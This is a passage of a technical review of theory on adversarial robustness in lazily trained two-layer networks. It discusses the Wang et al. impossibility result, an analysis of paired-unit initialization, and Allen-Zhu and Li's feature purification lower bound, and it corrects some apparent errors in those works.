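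A corollary bounds the robust error, which is the fraction of inputs that an attack can get the network to misclassify. For any data distribution on the unit sphere, with probability at least $1-10p$ over the random initialization, every network in the set has a robust error of at least 0.9. By the theorem, the attack fails on at most a fraction $p$ of the inputs, on average over initializations, so by Markov's inequality the chance that it fails on more than a tenth of them is at most $10p$. The result holds even when the distribution is easy to classify, and it does not depend on the labels.

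Wang and colleagues also point out that multiplying all the weights of a ReLU network by a positive number does not change the sign of its output. The theorem therefore extends to networks whose weights have moved far from initialization, if rescaling brings them back into the set.

The width has to lie in a window,

$$\max\Big\{d^{2.4},\;C_3\log\frac1p\Big\}\;\le\;m\;\le\;C_4\,e^{d^{0.24}} .$$

For MNIST, with $d=784$, the lower end is about 9 million units. The upper end grows faster than any power of $d$, but with $C_4=1$ it is only about 140 units for MNIST and does not exceed the lower end until $d$ reaches about 3 million. Wang and colleagues do not give a value for $C_4$, so these figures are only a rough guide, but they suggest that the theorem describes very high dimensions rather than MNIST.

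### Three estimates behind the proof

The proof compares how large the output is with how steeply it changes.

Before training, the output at $x$ is a sum of many small terms with random signs, and its standard deviation is $\sqrt{1/2}\approx0.7$. Moving every unit by at most $C_0/\sqrt m$ changes the output by at most $C_0$, so the output is of order 1 in any dimension.

The gradient with respect to the input is much larger:

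$$\nabla_xf(W,x)=\frac{1}{\sqrt m}\sum_{r=1}^m a_r\,\sigma'(w_r\cdot x)\,w_r .$$

About half the units are active at $x$, and each contributes a weight vector of length about $\sqrt d$ with a random sign. The sum has length about $\sqrt{d/2}$, which is 19.8 for MNIST. Shifting the weight vectors directly changes this sum by at most $C_0$. It can also switch units on or off, but only those that start with $|w_r\cdot x|\le C_0/\sqrt m$. In a network of 100,000 units with $C_0=10$, about 2.5% of the units meet this condition. Wang and colleagues conclude that for large enough $d$ and $m$, the gradient's length stays at least $\sqrt d/4$.

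The last estimate shows that the gradient hardly changes along the attack's step. The gradient of a ReLU network changes only where units switch on or off, and a step of length $1/\sqrt d$ in a fixed direction switches few of them. But the attack's direction depends on the weights, so the estimate must hold for all directions at once. Wang and colleagues cover the possible directions and steps with a fine grid, and this argument produces both ends of the width window.

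An output of order 1 that falls at a rate of order $\sqrt d$ reaches zero within a distance of order $1/\sqrt d$. For an untrained network on MNIST, the typical distance is $0.7/19.8\approx0.036$, or less than 4% of the length of the input.

The estimates are informative only when $\sqrt d$ is much larger than $C_0$. With $d=784$ and $C_0=10$, they allow an output of 10.7 and a gradient of only about 10, so an attack might need a step longer than the input. For a fixed dimension, the proof therefore does not rule out a robust network when $C_0$ is moderately large.

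### Where the fragility of random networks comes from

The proof builds on earlier results about networks with random weights, which *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (Daniely, 2025) summarizes. Daniely and Shacham proved in 2020 that random ReLU networks have adversarial examples if each layer is narrower than the one before, and that gradient descent on the input with small steps finds them. Bubeck and co-authors showed that a single gradient step is enough for two-layer networks over a wide range of widths. Bartlett and co-authors extended this to deeper networks whose layers do not differ exponentially in width, and Montanari and Wu then removed the width condition. Their result suggests that the upper end of Wang and colleagues' window may also come from the method of proof, although nobody seems to have shown this for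 networks that have moved from their starting weights.

Daniely gives a simpler argument, which also covers convolutional networks. It uses the fact that, in high dimensions, any set that fills half of a sphere comes very close to almost every point on the sphere. For example, in 784 dimensions, 99.7% of the unit sphere lies inside a given hemisphere or within 0.1 of it.

If every activation function in the network is odd, meaning $\sigma(-z)=-\sigma(z)$, then the network's output is odd too, so it is nonnegative on half of the sphere and nonpositive on the other half. Almost every point is therefore close to an input with the opposite sign. The random first layer has no preferred direction, so a fixed input is as likely to be close to such an input as a random point on the sphere is. For a fully connected first layer, Daniely proves that with probability at least $1-2e^{-\tau^2/32}$, an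 input with the opposite sign lies within $\tau/\sqrt{d-2}$ times the length of the original input. The constants are loose, and for MNIST the distance guaranteed with 99% probability is 0.47 times the input's length. A second theorem covers ReLU networks of fixed depth, with extra logarithmic factors.

For convolutional networks, $d$ is the number of channels at each position, not the total number of inputs. A colour photograph has only three channels, so the theorem gives little information about ordinary image networks. It also proves only that adversarial examples exist and gives no algorithm for finding them.

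Both of Daniely's theorems exclude the case where the network outputs exactly zero at the original input. This case is very unlikely in a network with independent random weights, but antisymmetric initialization makes the output zero at every input.

The argument also explains how a trained network might avoid this fragility. A linear classifier $v\cdot x$ also splits the sphere in half, and at most points it is as fragile as a random network. But it can be robust on a dataset if $v$ is chosen to keep the data far from the boundary. The initial function has no such advantage because it was drawn independently of the data.

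### Experiments on two digits

Wang and colleagues tested their theorem on MNIST images of the digits 0 and 1, with 12,665 training images and 2,115 test images. They varied $d$ between 25 and 784 by reducing the images' resolution. The networks had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 units, so at full resolution even the widest was far narrower than the theorem requires.

In the first set of experiments, they trained networks on clean images and stopped if any unit moved further than $C_0/\sqrt m$, with $C_0$ between 10 and 40. Every network had a test error below 1%. For each test image, they then looked for the shortest step along the gradient that changed the predicted digit. As the theory predicts, the gradient grew roughly like $\sqrt d$, and the shortest successful step, relative to the length of the image, shrank like $1/\sqrt d$. The step had to be larger for networks with a larger $C_0$.

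The second set used adversarial training. After each pass of weight updates, the algorithm moved any unit that had left the allowed ball back onto it. Wang and colleagues then measured accuracy under a PGD attack, on images scaled to length 1. They report two thresholds:

- With 1,000 units and $C_0=10$, robust accuracy fell sharply once the attack radius exceeded about $5/\sqrt d$, and it reached zero for slightly stronger attacks. For full-size images this threshold is 0.18.
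- With full-size images and an attack radius of 0.2, robust accuracy was zero when the units had to stay well within $25/\sqrt m$ of their starting values. Slightly beyond that distance, the networks became completely robust to the attack.

Both thresholds scale as the theorem suggests. Wang and colleagues concluded from the second that robustness may require leaving the lazy regime. The experiments show that networks confined to a small enough ball are fragile, even on a very easy task and after adversarial training. But Wang and colleagues did not measure whether the features changed once the networks left the ball.

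### The reply to the convergence theorem

Wang and colleagues say that their result does not contradict the theorem of Gao and colleagues. That theorem assumes that a robust classifier exists, bounds only the gap to the best network in the ball, and concerns training error, whereas Wang and colleagues' corollary concerns new inputs.

To argue that the assumption may also be false, they set aside some "potentially unimportant" differences between the two settings, including smooth versus non-smooth activations and "tied vs. non-tied weights in the last layer". The tied weights are probably the paired units of the antisymmetric initialization. If so, this difference matters because pairing removes the function the proof relies on.

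### A robust lazy network with paired units

The following calculation is not taken from any of the papers discussed here, but it is short enough to check by hand. Start the units in pairs with the same weight vector $w_p$ and opposite signs, so that the network outputs zero everywhere. Choose a vector $v$ and move each unit by

$$\Delta_r=\frac{a_r\,v}{\sqrt m} .$$

Each unit moves by $\|v\|/\sqrt m$, so the network stays in the set that Wang and colleagues consider if $\|v\|\le C_0$. To first order, the output is

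$$\frac{1}{\sqrt m}\sum_{r=1}^m a_r\,\sigma'(w_r\cdot x)\,\frac{a_r\,v\cdot x}{\sqrt m}=(v\cdot x)\;\frac1m\sum_{r=1}^m\sigma'(w_r\cdot x)\;\approx\;\frac{v\cdot x}{2},$$

because each sign appears twice and cancels, and about half the units are active. The network has become a linear classifier.

The kinks of ReLU do not spoil this. With $u=v\cdot x/\sqrt m$, the exact output is

$$f(W,x)=\frac{1}{\sqrt m}\sum_{\text{pairs}}\big[\sigma(w_p\cdot x+u)-\sigma(w_p\cdot x-u)\big].$$

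ReLU never decreases, so no bracket has the opposite sign to $v\cdot x$. If at least one pair is active, the network's output therefore has the same sign as $v\cdot x$. In a random network with many more units than input dimensions, it is almost certain that every input activates at least one pair.

Now suppose that the data are linearly separable with margin $\gamma$, meaning that some vector $v$ satisfies $y\,(v\cdot x)/\|v\|\ge\gamma$ for every example. A perturbation shorter than $\gamma$ cannot change the sign of $v\cdot x$, so it cannot change the network's answer. The network is therefore robust at a radius that depends on neither the dimension nor the width. The conclusion of Wang and colleagues' theorem thus fails for paired units, which violate the theorem's assumption of independent signs.

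For example, with $\gamma=0.5$ and $C_0=4$, the network's output has magnitude at least about 1 on clean data and at least about 0.5 under an attack of radius 0.25. In 10,000 dimensions, $1/\sqrt d$ is only 0.01.

The proof fails at the gradient estimate. With independent signs, the initial gradient has length $\sqrt{d/2}$, and a shift of order $1/\sqrt m$ per unit is too small to change it much. With paired units, the initial gradient is zero. After the shift it is about $v/2$, with length $C_0/2$, which does not grow with the dimension.

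The same shift works for smooth, increasing activation functions, which the convergence theorem for one hidden layer covers. For a smooth version of ReLU whose average slope is also one half, a margin of 0.5 and an attack radius of 0.25, setting $C_0=18$ makes the output under attack at least about $18\times0.25/2=2.25$ in the right direction, so the cross-entropy loss is at most about 0.1. With $R=18$, $\tau=0.1$ and all constants set to 1, the theorem's width of order $R^4/\tau^2$ is about 10 million units. This width is large but does not grow with the dimension. At this width, adversarial training provably reaches a low surrogate loss.

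This does not establish Gao and colleagues' assumption, which requires outputs within $\tau$ of the labels throughout each perturbation set. But their convergence theorem needs only a low robust loss near initialization.

Nonlinear classifiers can also be robust. By the kernel-distance bound for the infinite-width ReLU kernel, a function of norm 4 that outputs $\pm1$ at an input keeps its sign under every rotation of that input by up to about 0.16 radians, in any dimension. With paired units, a lazy network is therefore robust if it fits the data at a small norm. Many tasks may not allow such a fit, but that limitation would come from the task rather than the random initialization.

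The initial function can also be removed without pairing. In the scaling Zhang and colleagues used for their convergence proof, the initial gradient has a length of about $\sqrt{d/2}\,m^{-1/3}$. They require a width of at least order $d^3$, so this gradient becomes negligible in high dimension.

Wang and colleagues' theorem still applies to a network with the usual independent random weights under their scaling, and practitioners rarely pair units. Their objection may also apply to Gao and colleagues' theorem for deep networks, which doesn't rely on pairing. Settling that would require extending Wang and colleagues' result to more layers, which they list as future work.

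### What happens beyond a distance of 25

In the experiments with independent signs, robustness returned when units could move about $25/\sqrt m$. The 25 is close to $\sqrt{784}=28$, the scale on which a network can overcome its initial function without learning any features.

To see why, write ReLU as $\sigma(z)=z/2+|z|/2$. The initial function then splits into a linear half and an even half:

$$f_0(x)=\frac{g\cdot x}{2}+\frac{1}{2\sqrt m}\sum_{r=1}^m a_r\,|w_r\cdot x|,\qquad g=\frac{1}{\sqrt m}\sum_{r=1}^m a_r\,w_r .$$

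The vector $g$ has length about $\sqrt d=28$. Moving each unit by $-a_r\,g/\sqrt m$ adds $-g\cdot x/2$, which cancels the linear half and requires $C_0\approx28$. The even half contributes equally to the gradient, but in a different direction at each input, so no single shift of this kind removes it everywhere. A shift by $a_r\,v/\sqrt m$ changes the gradient by only $v/2$, so cancelling the entire gradient at one input requires $C_0\approx40$.

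A network can also leave the initial function in place and add a linear function large enough to outweigh it. For example, with a data margin of 0.5, an attack radius of 0.2 and $\|v\|=21$, the added function $v\cdot x/2$ has a magnitude of at least 5.25 on the data, and the initial function typically reduces this by at most about 0.7. The gradients of the added and initial functions have lengths 10.5 and 19.8 and are nearly perpendicular, so their sum has length about 22.4, and the attack can change the output by roughly $0.2\times22.4\approx4.5$. This is just less than the remaining 4.55, so the network is typically robust from about $C_0=21$ upwards.

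The margin of 0.5 is an assumption, so the closeness of 21 to 25 doesn't confirm the estimate. The estimate also fails to reproduce the other threshold, predicting a robust radius of about 0.09 for $C_0=10$, half of what Wang and colleagues measured. Part of the reason may be that their network had only 1,000 units, so each could move by up to 0.32. That is enough to switch about a quarter of them on or off at a given input, which makes the linear approximation poor.

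The estimate does show that the required $C_0$ is of order $\sqrt d$, which the theorem excludes by holding $C_0$ constant as the dimension grows. Whether a network that moves its units by $25/\sqrt m$ is still lazy depends on its width. With 1,000 units, the distance is 0.79, and more than half the units could switch at a given input. With 100,000 units, it is 0.08, and only about 6% could. As the width grows further at a fixed dimension, the network still leaves Wang and colleagues' ball, but its features change less and less. The return of robustness is therefore not good evidence for feature learning in very wide networks, though it might be in narrow ones.

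### Whether training removes the initial function

If the initial function causes the fragility, it matters how much of that function remains after training. Dohmatob and Bietti (2022) address this in *On the (Non-)Robustness of Two-Layer Neural Networks in Different Learning Regimes* by writing a lazy network as the sum of its initial function and a tangent part, which is linear in the weight changes.

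They consider a regression task with Gaussian inputs, a quadratic target $f^*(x)=x^\top Bx+b_0$ and unlimited training data, so noise and small samples cannot cause any of the effects. The width and the dimension grow together at a fixed ratio $m/d$. They define fragility as the average squared length of the network's input gradient, divided by the same quantity for the target. A value of 1 means the network is as steep as the target on average. Fragility differs from accuracy under attack, since a constant function has zero fragility but does not fit the target.

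With squared activations and $B$ proportional to the identity matrix, the tangent part alone has a test error of $1-m/d$ relative to a constant prediction and a fragility of $m/d$, as long as $m\le d$. With half as many units as input dimensions, the error and the fragility are both 0.5. The tangent part is then less steep than the target only because it has learned part of the target. Once $m$ reaches $d$, it fits the target exactly and is equally steep. In this setting, lazy training without the initial function adds no fragility of its own.

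Dohmatob and Bietti then add the initial function $f_0$ back, which their Theorem 6.2 says leaves the test error unchanged but adds the fragility of $f_0$ to that of the trained network. The claim about fragility cannot be correct as printed. If $m\ge d$, the test error goes to zero, so the trained network approaches the target $f^*$ and must be as steep as the target. The proof appears to compute the gradient of the tangent part alone. That part has to fit $f^*-f_0$, so it contains a $-f_0$ term that makes it steep, but adding $f_0$ back cancels this term.

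Complete cancellation is always possible in their model. For the activation $z^2$, moving each weight vector $w_r$ by $-w_r/2$ adds exactly $-f_0$ to the linear formula. This movement is half the length of the weight vector, which is allowed because the model does not limit how far the weights can move. In Wang and colleagues' setting, the limit of $C_0/\sqrt m$ rules out such large movements, so most of the initial gradient must remain.

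A second result by Dohmatob and Bietti shows more clearly when the initial function survives. They train only the output weights, starting from random values $z_0$, with a penalty of strength $\lambda$ on the change. Let $U$ be the matrix of average products of the hidden units' outputs. The trained weights equal those of a network that started from zero output weights, plus a remainder

$$\lambda\,(U+\lambda I)^{-1}z_0 .$$

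Along an eigenvector of $U$ with eigenvalue $u$, a fraction $\lambda/(u+\lambda)$ of the initial weights remains after training. With $\lambda=0.1$, this fraction is 9% for $u=1$ and 91% for $u=0.01$. It is zero without a penalty, and a very large penalty keeps the network at its initialization. The initial weights that remain increase both the average test error and the average fragility.

Dohmatob and Bietti treat the penalty as a stand-in for early stopping, with a training time proportional to $1/\lambda$. Early stopping therefore has a drawback as well as its benefit for the norm, because it leaves more of the initial function in place, especially in the directions with small eigenvalues. A network that starts at zero gets the benefit without this drawback.

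With limited data, even training to convergence only partly removes the initial function. Ordinary lazy training corrects $f_0$ exactly at the training inputs but not between them, where an attacker looks for errors. Adversarial training also corrects the function at perturbed inputs, but this requires the weights to move further, as the experiments with a limited $C_0$ illustrate.

### An experiment that could separate the explanations

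A small change to Wang and colleagues' experiment would test this account. One would run the same adversarial training on the same digits from three starts: independent signs, paired units, and independent signs with the initial output subtracted from the network's output throughout. All three networks would have the same width and the same limit $C_0/\sqrt m$.

If the initial function causes the fragility, the first network should again fail near $5/\sqrt d$, while the attack size that the other two can withstand should depend mainly on the data's margin. At full resolution with $C_0=10$, those two should remain accurate at the radius of 0.2 where the original networks failed, provided the two digits are separable with a large enough margin. If all three fail at the same radius, the limitation is in the functions that small weight changes can represent, and Wang and colleagues' interpretation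 would be much stronger. It would be best to compare the starts separately at each resolution, because shrinking the images may also change the margin.

One could find out what happens beyond $25/\sqrt m$ by training a linearized copy of each network, which uses the first-order formula and so cannot change its features. At widths of 100,000 units or more, the real networks would stay close to their linearized copies unless something other than lazy training takes place. If the copies become robust at the same distance as the real networks, feature learning is not the reason for the robustness. Feature learning probably is the reason if only the real networks become robust and their empirical tangent kernels have changed substantially.

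The digits 0 and 1 are a poor choice for this second test because a linear classifier already separates them almost perfectly. A harder pair of digits, or all ten, would show whether fixed features are still enough when the robust classifier cannot be close to linear.

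## Classification tasks that fixed features cannot solve robustly

For some tasks, a linear classifier can label every clean input correctly, but no classifier close to linear is robust. Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Feature Purification*, study such a task for two-layer ReLU networks. They prove that functions built from polynomially many random tangent features do no better under attack than always giving the same answer, while adversarial training finds a robust network if the hidden weights can change substantially. The printed theorem needs two corrections and applies only in enormous dimensions.

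The data follow a sparse coding model, in which each input combines a few of many hidden directions. The lower bound needs only the simplest case, where the hidden directions are the coordinate axes and there is no noise. An input $x$ then has length about 1 and $d$ coordinates, about $k$ of which are nonzero. The nonzero coordinates have random signs and magnitudes between $1/\sqrt k$ and 1, with many near $1/\sqrt k$. The label is $y=\mathrm{sgn}(w^*\cdot x)$, where all entries of $w^*$ have similar magnitudes.

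### Why a robust classifier has to ignore small coordinates

When $d=10^6$, $k=d^{0.36}\approx145$, and every entry of $w^*$ is 1, the linear classifier $w^*\cdot x$ adds up the coordinates, and its output is typically about 1 in magnitude. An attacker who shifts every coordinate by $10^{-6}$ against the label changes the sum by 1, which is enough to flip a typical answer. This perturbation has Euclidean length $10^{-6}\times\sqrt{10^6}=0.001$. Almost all of its effect comes from the 999,855 coordinates that were zero and carried no information about the label.

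A better classifier drops those coordinates:

$$f(x)=\sum_{i=1}^d w_i^*\,x_i\,\mathbb 1\big\{|x_i|\ge\tfrac{1}{2\sqrt k}\big\}.$$

The smallest nonzero coordinates have size $1/\sqrt k\approx0.083$, and the threshold is half of that, about 0.042. On clean data this classifier gives the same output as the linear one. An attacker's perturbation of length 0.01, ten times what defeats the linear classifier, cannot push any coordinate across the threshold. It can only alter the 145 active coordinates, and their sum changes by at most $\sqrt{145}\times0.01\approx0.12$. Only inputs already close to the decision boundary change their label.

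Allen-Zhu and Li show that the threshold classifier keeps nearly all its accuracy against perturbations much shorter than $1/\sqrt k$, and that no classifier can be robust at a radius of larger order. For linear classifiers, the limit is of order $1/\sqrt d$. In the example, the two radii are of order 0.083 and 0.001, which differ by a factor of 83.

The gap is wider under the $\ell_\infty$ attack used in the lower bound, which can change every coordinate by up to $\tau$. The linear classifier fails at about $\tau=1/d=10^{-6}$. The threshold classifier fails only at roughly $\tau=1/k\approx0.007$, when the shifts of the $k$ active coordinates add up to about 1.

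A pair of ReLU units can filter out a small coordinate, since $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_i-b)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i-b)$ is zero whenever $|x_i|\le b$. This requires hidden weights that point along individual coordinates. A unit with random weights responds to a mixture of all the coordinates, so whether it is active gives almost no information about whether one particular coordinate is small.

To reproduce the labels, a low-degree polynomial applied to each coordinate has to be nearly proportional to that coordinate from 0.083 to 1. It is then also nearly linear around zero, so it passes on the attacker's small shifts. Cubing each coordinate would suppress these shifts. For $\tau=0.001$, the largest total contribution from the zero coordinates falls from 1,000 to 0.001. However, a coordinate of size 1 then counts about 1,700 times as much as one of size 0.083, instead of the correct 12 times, so the classifier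 mostly follows the largest coordinate and often gets the label wrong.

### The lower bound and its conditions

The theorem concerns functions of the form

$$p(x)=\sum_{i=1}^m (v_i\cdot x)\;\mathbb E_{\rho_i}\big[\mathbb 1\{w_i\cdot x+\rho_i\ge b_i\}-\mathbb 1\{-w_i\cdot x+\rho_i\ge b_i\}\big].$$

Each $w_i$ is a fixed random Gaussian vector, $b_i$ is a bias, and $\rho_i$ is Gaussian noise that smooths the activation. The biases and noise levels are at most $d^{o(1)}$, so they grow more slowly than any positive power of $d$. Training can set the coefficient vectors $v_i$ to any value.

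Theorem 5.6, with its condition on $k$ corrected, states the following. For every constant $C>1$ there is a constant $c>0$ such that, if the width is at most $d^C$, $k=d^c$, and the attacker may change each coordinate by up to $\tau=k^{-100}$, then with high probability over the $w_i$ every function $p$ has robust error

$$\mathcal E^r(p)\ge\frac{1-o(1)}{2}.$$

Corollary 5.7 gives the same bound for every polynomial of constant degree. A classifier that always outputs $+1$ has a robust error of one half, so the bound cannot be stronger.

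By contrast, Theorem 5.4 shows that adversarial training brings the robust error of a two-layer network close to zero at a radius of about $k^{-1.76}$. Training can use an attack as simple as FGSM, and the resulting network is robust to every attack of that radius.

The main text gives the condition as $k=1/d^c$, which would make the number of nonzero coordinates less than one. Theorem G.1 in the appendix instead fixes a small constant $c_6$, sets $\tau=d^{-c_6}$, and allows any $k$ from $d^{c_6/100}$ to $d^{0.5-c_6/100}$. At the lower end of this range, $\tau$ equals $k^{-100}$, so the condition should read $k=d^c$, with $c=c_6/100$.

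A comparison between the two kinds of model needs a value of $k$ that both theorems cover, and a radius at which the random features fail but the trained network doesn't. The appendix gives the trained network a radius of $k^{-1.75}d^{-c_0}$, where its width is $d^{1+c_0}$. This exceeds $d^{-c_6}$ only if $c_0<c_6$ and

$$k<d^{(c_6-c_0)/1.75}.$$

Such values exist because $c_0$ can be arbitrarily small. But the proof requires $c_6 \le 1/(100{,}000\,(C+1))$, so $k$ is at most about $d^{0.000003}$. Even $k=2$ would require $d$ to exceed $10^{100{,}000}$. The exponents in the proof are loose, and a more careful count would greatly reduce the required $d$, though probably not to the dimensions of real images.

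Allen-Zhu and Li also prove that clean training alone leaves a two-layer network open to attack, but that proof requires $k$ to be at least about $d^{0.3334}$, which is far outside this range. They therefore prove a gap between adversarial and clean training and another between adversarial training and random features, but not both for the same value of $k$.

### How one perturbation defeats a function on most inputs

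The proof uses the fact that $x$ and $-x$ are equally likely and have opposite labels. If one perturbation $\delta$ gives $p(x+\delta)$ and $p(-x+\delta)$ the same sign, $p$ misclassifies one of the two.

For a linear function $p(x)=v\cdot x$, the strongest perturbation shifts each coordinate by $\tau$ in the direction of $v_i$, which gives $p(\delta)=\tau\sum_i|v_i|$. Now take $q$ inputs $x_1,\dots,x_q$ that share no nonzero coordinates. Their outputs depend on separate parts of $v$, and no coordinate is larger than 1, so

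$$\sum_{j=1}^q|p(x_j)|\;\le\;\sum_i|v_i|\;=\;\frac{p(\delta)}{\tau}.$$

An input therefore contributes at most $p(\delta)/(q\tau)$ to the output on average. If $q\tau$ is large, this is much less than $p(\delta)$, so the perturbation determines the sign of the output for nearly every $x_j$ and $-x_j$, and the function is wrong on about half of them.

Allen-Zhu and Li use $q=\sqrt d$. Each input has only about $k$ nonzero coordinates, and $k\sqrt d$ is much smaller than $d$, so one can draw $\sqrt d$ inputs jointly so that each follows the data distribution but no two share a nonzero coordinate.

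For a polynomial of degree $r$, the same kind of bound holds with $\tau^r$ in place of $\tau$, up to logarithms. The perturbation then dominates when $\tau$ is well above $q^{-1/r}$. With $d=10^6$ and $q=1{,}000$, this threshold is 0.001 for degree 1, about 0.03 for degree 2 and about 0.25 for degree 5. The argument only works with a stronger attack as the degree rises, which is why $k$ has to be such a small power of $d$. At a radius of $k^{-100}=d^{-100c}$, choosing $c$ well below $1/(200r)$ is enough.

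Terms of different degrees might cancel at $\delta$, so Allen-Zhu and Li multiply $\delta$ by a factor $s$ between $\tfrac12$ and 1. As a function of $s$, $p(s\delta)$ is a polynomial in one variable, and it cannot be small on the whole interval unless all its coefficients are small. Some choice of $s$ therefore avoids the cancellation.

The proof uses part of the attack to add Gaussian noise, which lets it reduce the random-feature functions to polynomials. Averaging over this noise turns each jump from 0 to 1 into a smooth curve with a Taylor series in $w_i\cdot x/(\tau\|w_i\|)$. This ratio is at most about $d^{-1/4}$ at the inputs that matter, so each additional degree shrinks the terms by about that factor. With at most $d^C$ features, the terms beyond some fixed degree are negligible, but that degree grows with $C$.

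The coefficients cannot be chosen to cancel all the low-degree terms and leave only the tail. Allen-Zhu and Li use the fact that independent random vectors in high dimension are nearly perpendicular to show that a term of degree slightly above $3C$ cannot vanish unless every $v_i$ does. This step would fail if the hidden weights could be chosen freely.

### A sign error in the definition of the features

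The formula for $p$ above follows the printed definition, but its minus sign is a mistake. As printed, $p(-x)=p(x)$. Since $x$ and $-x$ have opposite labels, such a function misclassifies half of the clean data, so the lower bound holds even without an attack.

Allen-Zhu and Li's own formula for their network's gradient has a plus sign there. The corrected function satisfies $p(-x)=-p(x)$, so it can fit the labels. If all the biases are zero, the averages of the two indicators sum to exactly 1 and $p$ is linear, so the argument for linear functions applies. With nonzero biases, the smoothed function is a linear function plus higher-degree terms proportional to the biases. The same proof seems to work for these terms, but it requires different coefficient estimates from those in the appendix.

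Allen-Zhu and Li derive the polynomial corollary from the theorem, arguing that a tangent kernel of polynomial size can represent constant-degree polynomials. The argument with non-overlapping inputs and a rescaled perturbation also proves the corollary directly, without random features, so the sign error does not invalidate it.

### Larger coefficients do not help

The theorem places no limit on the size of the $v_i$. Multiplying them all by a positive constant scales the function's responses to the input and to the perturbation equally, so the sign under attack does not change. A larger RKHS norm therefore does not provide robustness here, although it made robust fitting possible in the convergence theory.

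Pairing the units at initialization doesn't help either. Unlike the networks in Wang and colleagues' impossibility result, $p$ contains no initial function, and the weights may move any distance as long as the features stay fixed.

Choosing better features does help. Suppose the hidden weights are the coordinate vectors instead of random ones, every bias is $1/(2\sqrt k)$, and there is no smoothing noise. With $v_i$ equal to $w_i^*$ times the $i$-th coordinate vector, the corrected formula becomes

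$$p(x)=\sum_{i=1}^d w_i^*\,x_i\,\mathbb 1\big\{|x_i|\ge\tfrac1{2\sqrt k}\big\},$$

which is the threshold classifier. A model that is linear in its trainable weights can therefore solve the task robustly, provided that its fixed features already point in the right directions. In Allen-Zhu and Li's account, clean training brings the hidden weights close to those directions, and adversarial training then removes most of the small errors that an attacker could exploit.

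### Why a universal kernel does not contradict the bound

Gao and colleagues showed that the function space of a universal kernel contains a robust classifier for a finite training set if perturbation sets with different labels do not overlap. The sparse data usually meet this condition, because two inputs with different nonzero coordinates differ by at least $1/\sqrt k$ in some coordinate, so their perturbation sets do not overlap when $\tau < 1/(2\sqrt k)$. An infinitely wide lazy network with a universal kernel can therefore fit such training data robustly, even though every network covered by the lower bound fails.

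Both statements can hold because universality does not limit how many random features an approximation needs. In the bound, $c_6$ depends on the exponent $C$ of the width and shrinks as $C$ grows, so the radius $d^{-c_6}$ at which failure is proved rises towards 1. Once this radius exceeds the one the trained network can withstand, the theorem no longer shows that the trained network is more robust than the random features.

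This also means that the theorem does not give a single task on which lazy networks of every polynomial width fail. For a fixed $c$, consider the polynomial $\sum_i w_i^*x_i^r$ with an odd degree $r$. The attacker can contribute at most $d\,\tau^r=d^{\,1-100cr}$ through the zero coordinates. Once $r$ is somewhat larger than $1/(100c)$, this is less than the contribution of even the smallest nonzero coordinate. The polynomial weights the coordinates badly, but it still predicts the label better than chance, and the attack hardly affects it. A random-feature model wide enough to approximate the polynomial should also beat chance, at a width that is enormous but still polynomial in $d$.

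The bound is also consistent with the proof by Zhang and colleagues that polynomial width suffices for well-separated data. Shifting every coordinate by $\tau$ moves the input a Euclidean distance of $\tau\sqrt d$. Where the lower bound applies, this distance is far larger than the norm of the input, so their separation condition does not hold.

### How much the comparison network owes to its design

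Adversarial training in Theorem 5.4 has some help that ordinary training doesn't get. Allen-Zhu and Li raise the biases by hand during clean training and stop at $k^{-0.5001}$, just below the size of the smallest nonzero coordinates, so the threshold the task requires is partly built into the algorithm. They say gradient descent would find suitable biases by itself if the data contained enough noise of a particular kind, but they omit the proof. Adversarial training also starts from a network already trained on clean data, and the output weights stay fixed throughout.

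This help probably doesn't explain the gap, because the random features may have biases of any size up to $d^{o(1)}$, including the useful one. Instead, they lack hidden weights that point along the coordinates. But the help does mean that the theorem compares random features with a carefully designed training procedure, not with adversarial training as practitioners run it.

The data model is a more serious limitation. The argument depends on sparse inputs, a label that uses all the coordinates about equally, and an attacker who can change every coordinate at once. Allen-Zhu and Li note that on some data, such as well-conditioned mixtures of Gaussians with linear labels, even clean training reaches the best possible robust accuracy.

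Experiments also give reason not to extend the result to kernels in general. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) reports that kernel classifiers were consistently more robust than networks trained on clean data and, on certain datasets, came close to adversarially trained networks without any adversarial training. Adding random features made the models more robust in every case except a Laplacian kernel trained with squared loss. This agrees with the role of width in the lower bound, although many of the kernels tested are not tangent kernels. In the same study, Recursive Feature Machines, which are kernel methods that learn features, kept nearly all the robustness of the original kernels but could lose some of it after further rounds of feature learning.

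### Later theory on features and robustness

Later theoretical work has mostly addressed related questions instead of proving a second separation of this kind. *Fundamental tradeoffs between memorization and robustness* (Dohmatob, 2021) gives a lower bound for fixed features that depends on noisy labels instead of sparse inputs. The inputs come from a log-concave distribution with equal variance in every direction. Suppose an infinitely wide random-feature or tangent-kernel model memorizes even a fraction of its $n$ training examples. If $d$ is at least of order $n$, the root-mean-square length of the model's input gradient is at least of order $\sqrt n$. For a tangent-kernel model with $m$ hidden units, where $m$ grows in proportion to $d$, the bound is $\sqrt{n/m}$.

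With 10,000 examples, the first bound is about 100, and the second, with 1,000 units, is about 3. These are bounds on steepness, not robust error, and they don't show that a network with learned features would fit the same noisy labels with a smaller gradient.

*Robust Feature Learning for Multi-Index Models in High Dimensions* (2024) examines the benefit of learned features more directly, for targets that depend on only a few directions of a high-dimensional input. When the first-layer weights recover those directions, the effective dimension of the learning problem falls from the input dimension to the number of relevant directions. This reduction does not apply to the sparse task of Allen-Zhu and Li, because its label depends on all $d$ coordinates. There, learned features help by separating the coordinates so that the network can ignore the small ones.

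Learning features does not guarantee robustness. *Feature Averaging* (2024) describes data with $k$ underlying features for which a two-layer network can withstand perturbations of length $\sqrt d/3$. This robust network gives each feature its own ReLU unit with a threshold, much like the threshold classifier above. Gradient descent on the clean labels converges to a different network that is less robust by a factor of order $\sqrt k$.

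*Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* (2024) proves that, on data with robust and non-robust features in the sense of Ilyas and colleagues, standard training leads a two-layer network to a non-robust solution, while adversarial training leads it to a robust one. Both networks learn features, so the result supports the idea that the attack changes which features a network learns. It does not show whether a fixed kernel could do equally well on the same data.

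## What measurements of trained networks show about changing features

Convergence proofs for adversarial training assume that features stay fixed, while the sparse coding task needs them to change. Between 2020 and 2023, four groups tracked hidden weights or tangent kernels during adversarial training, and their measurements show which assumption is closer to practice. They used convolutional networks on small images from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, so their results may not carry over to larger models. In all four studies the features changed a great deal, so these networks were not in the lazy regime around their random initialization. It is less clear how much of the change depends on the attack, because clean training also produces most of it.

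### How far the hidden weights turn

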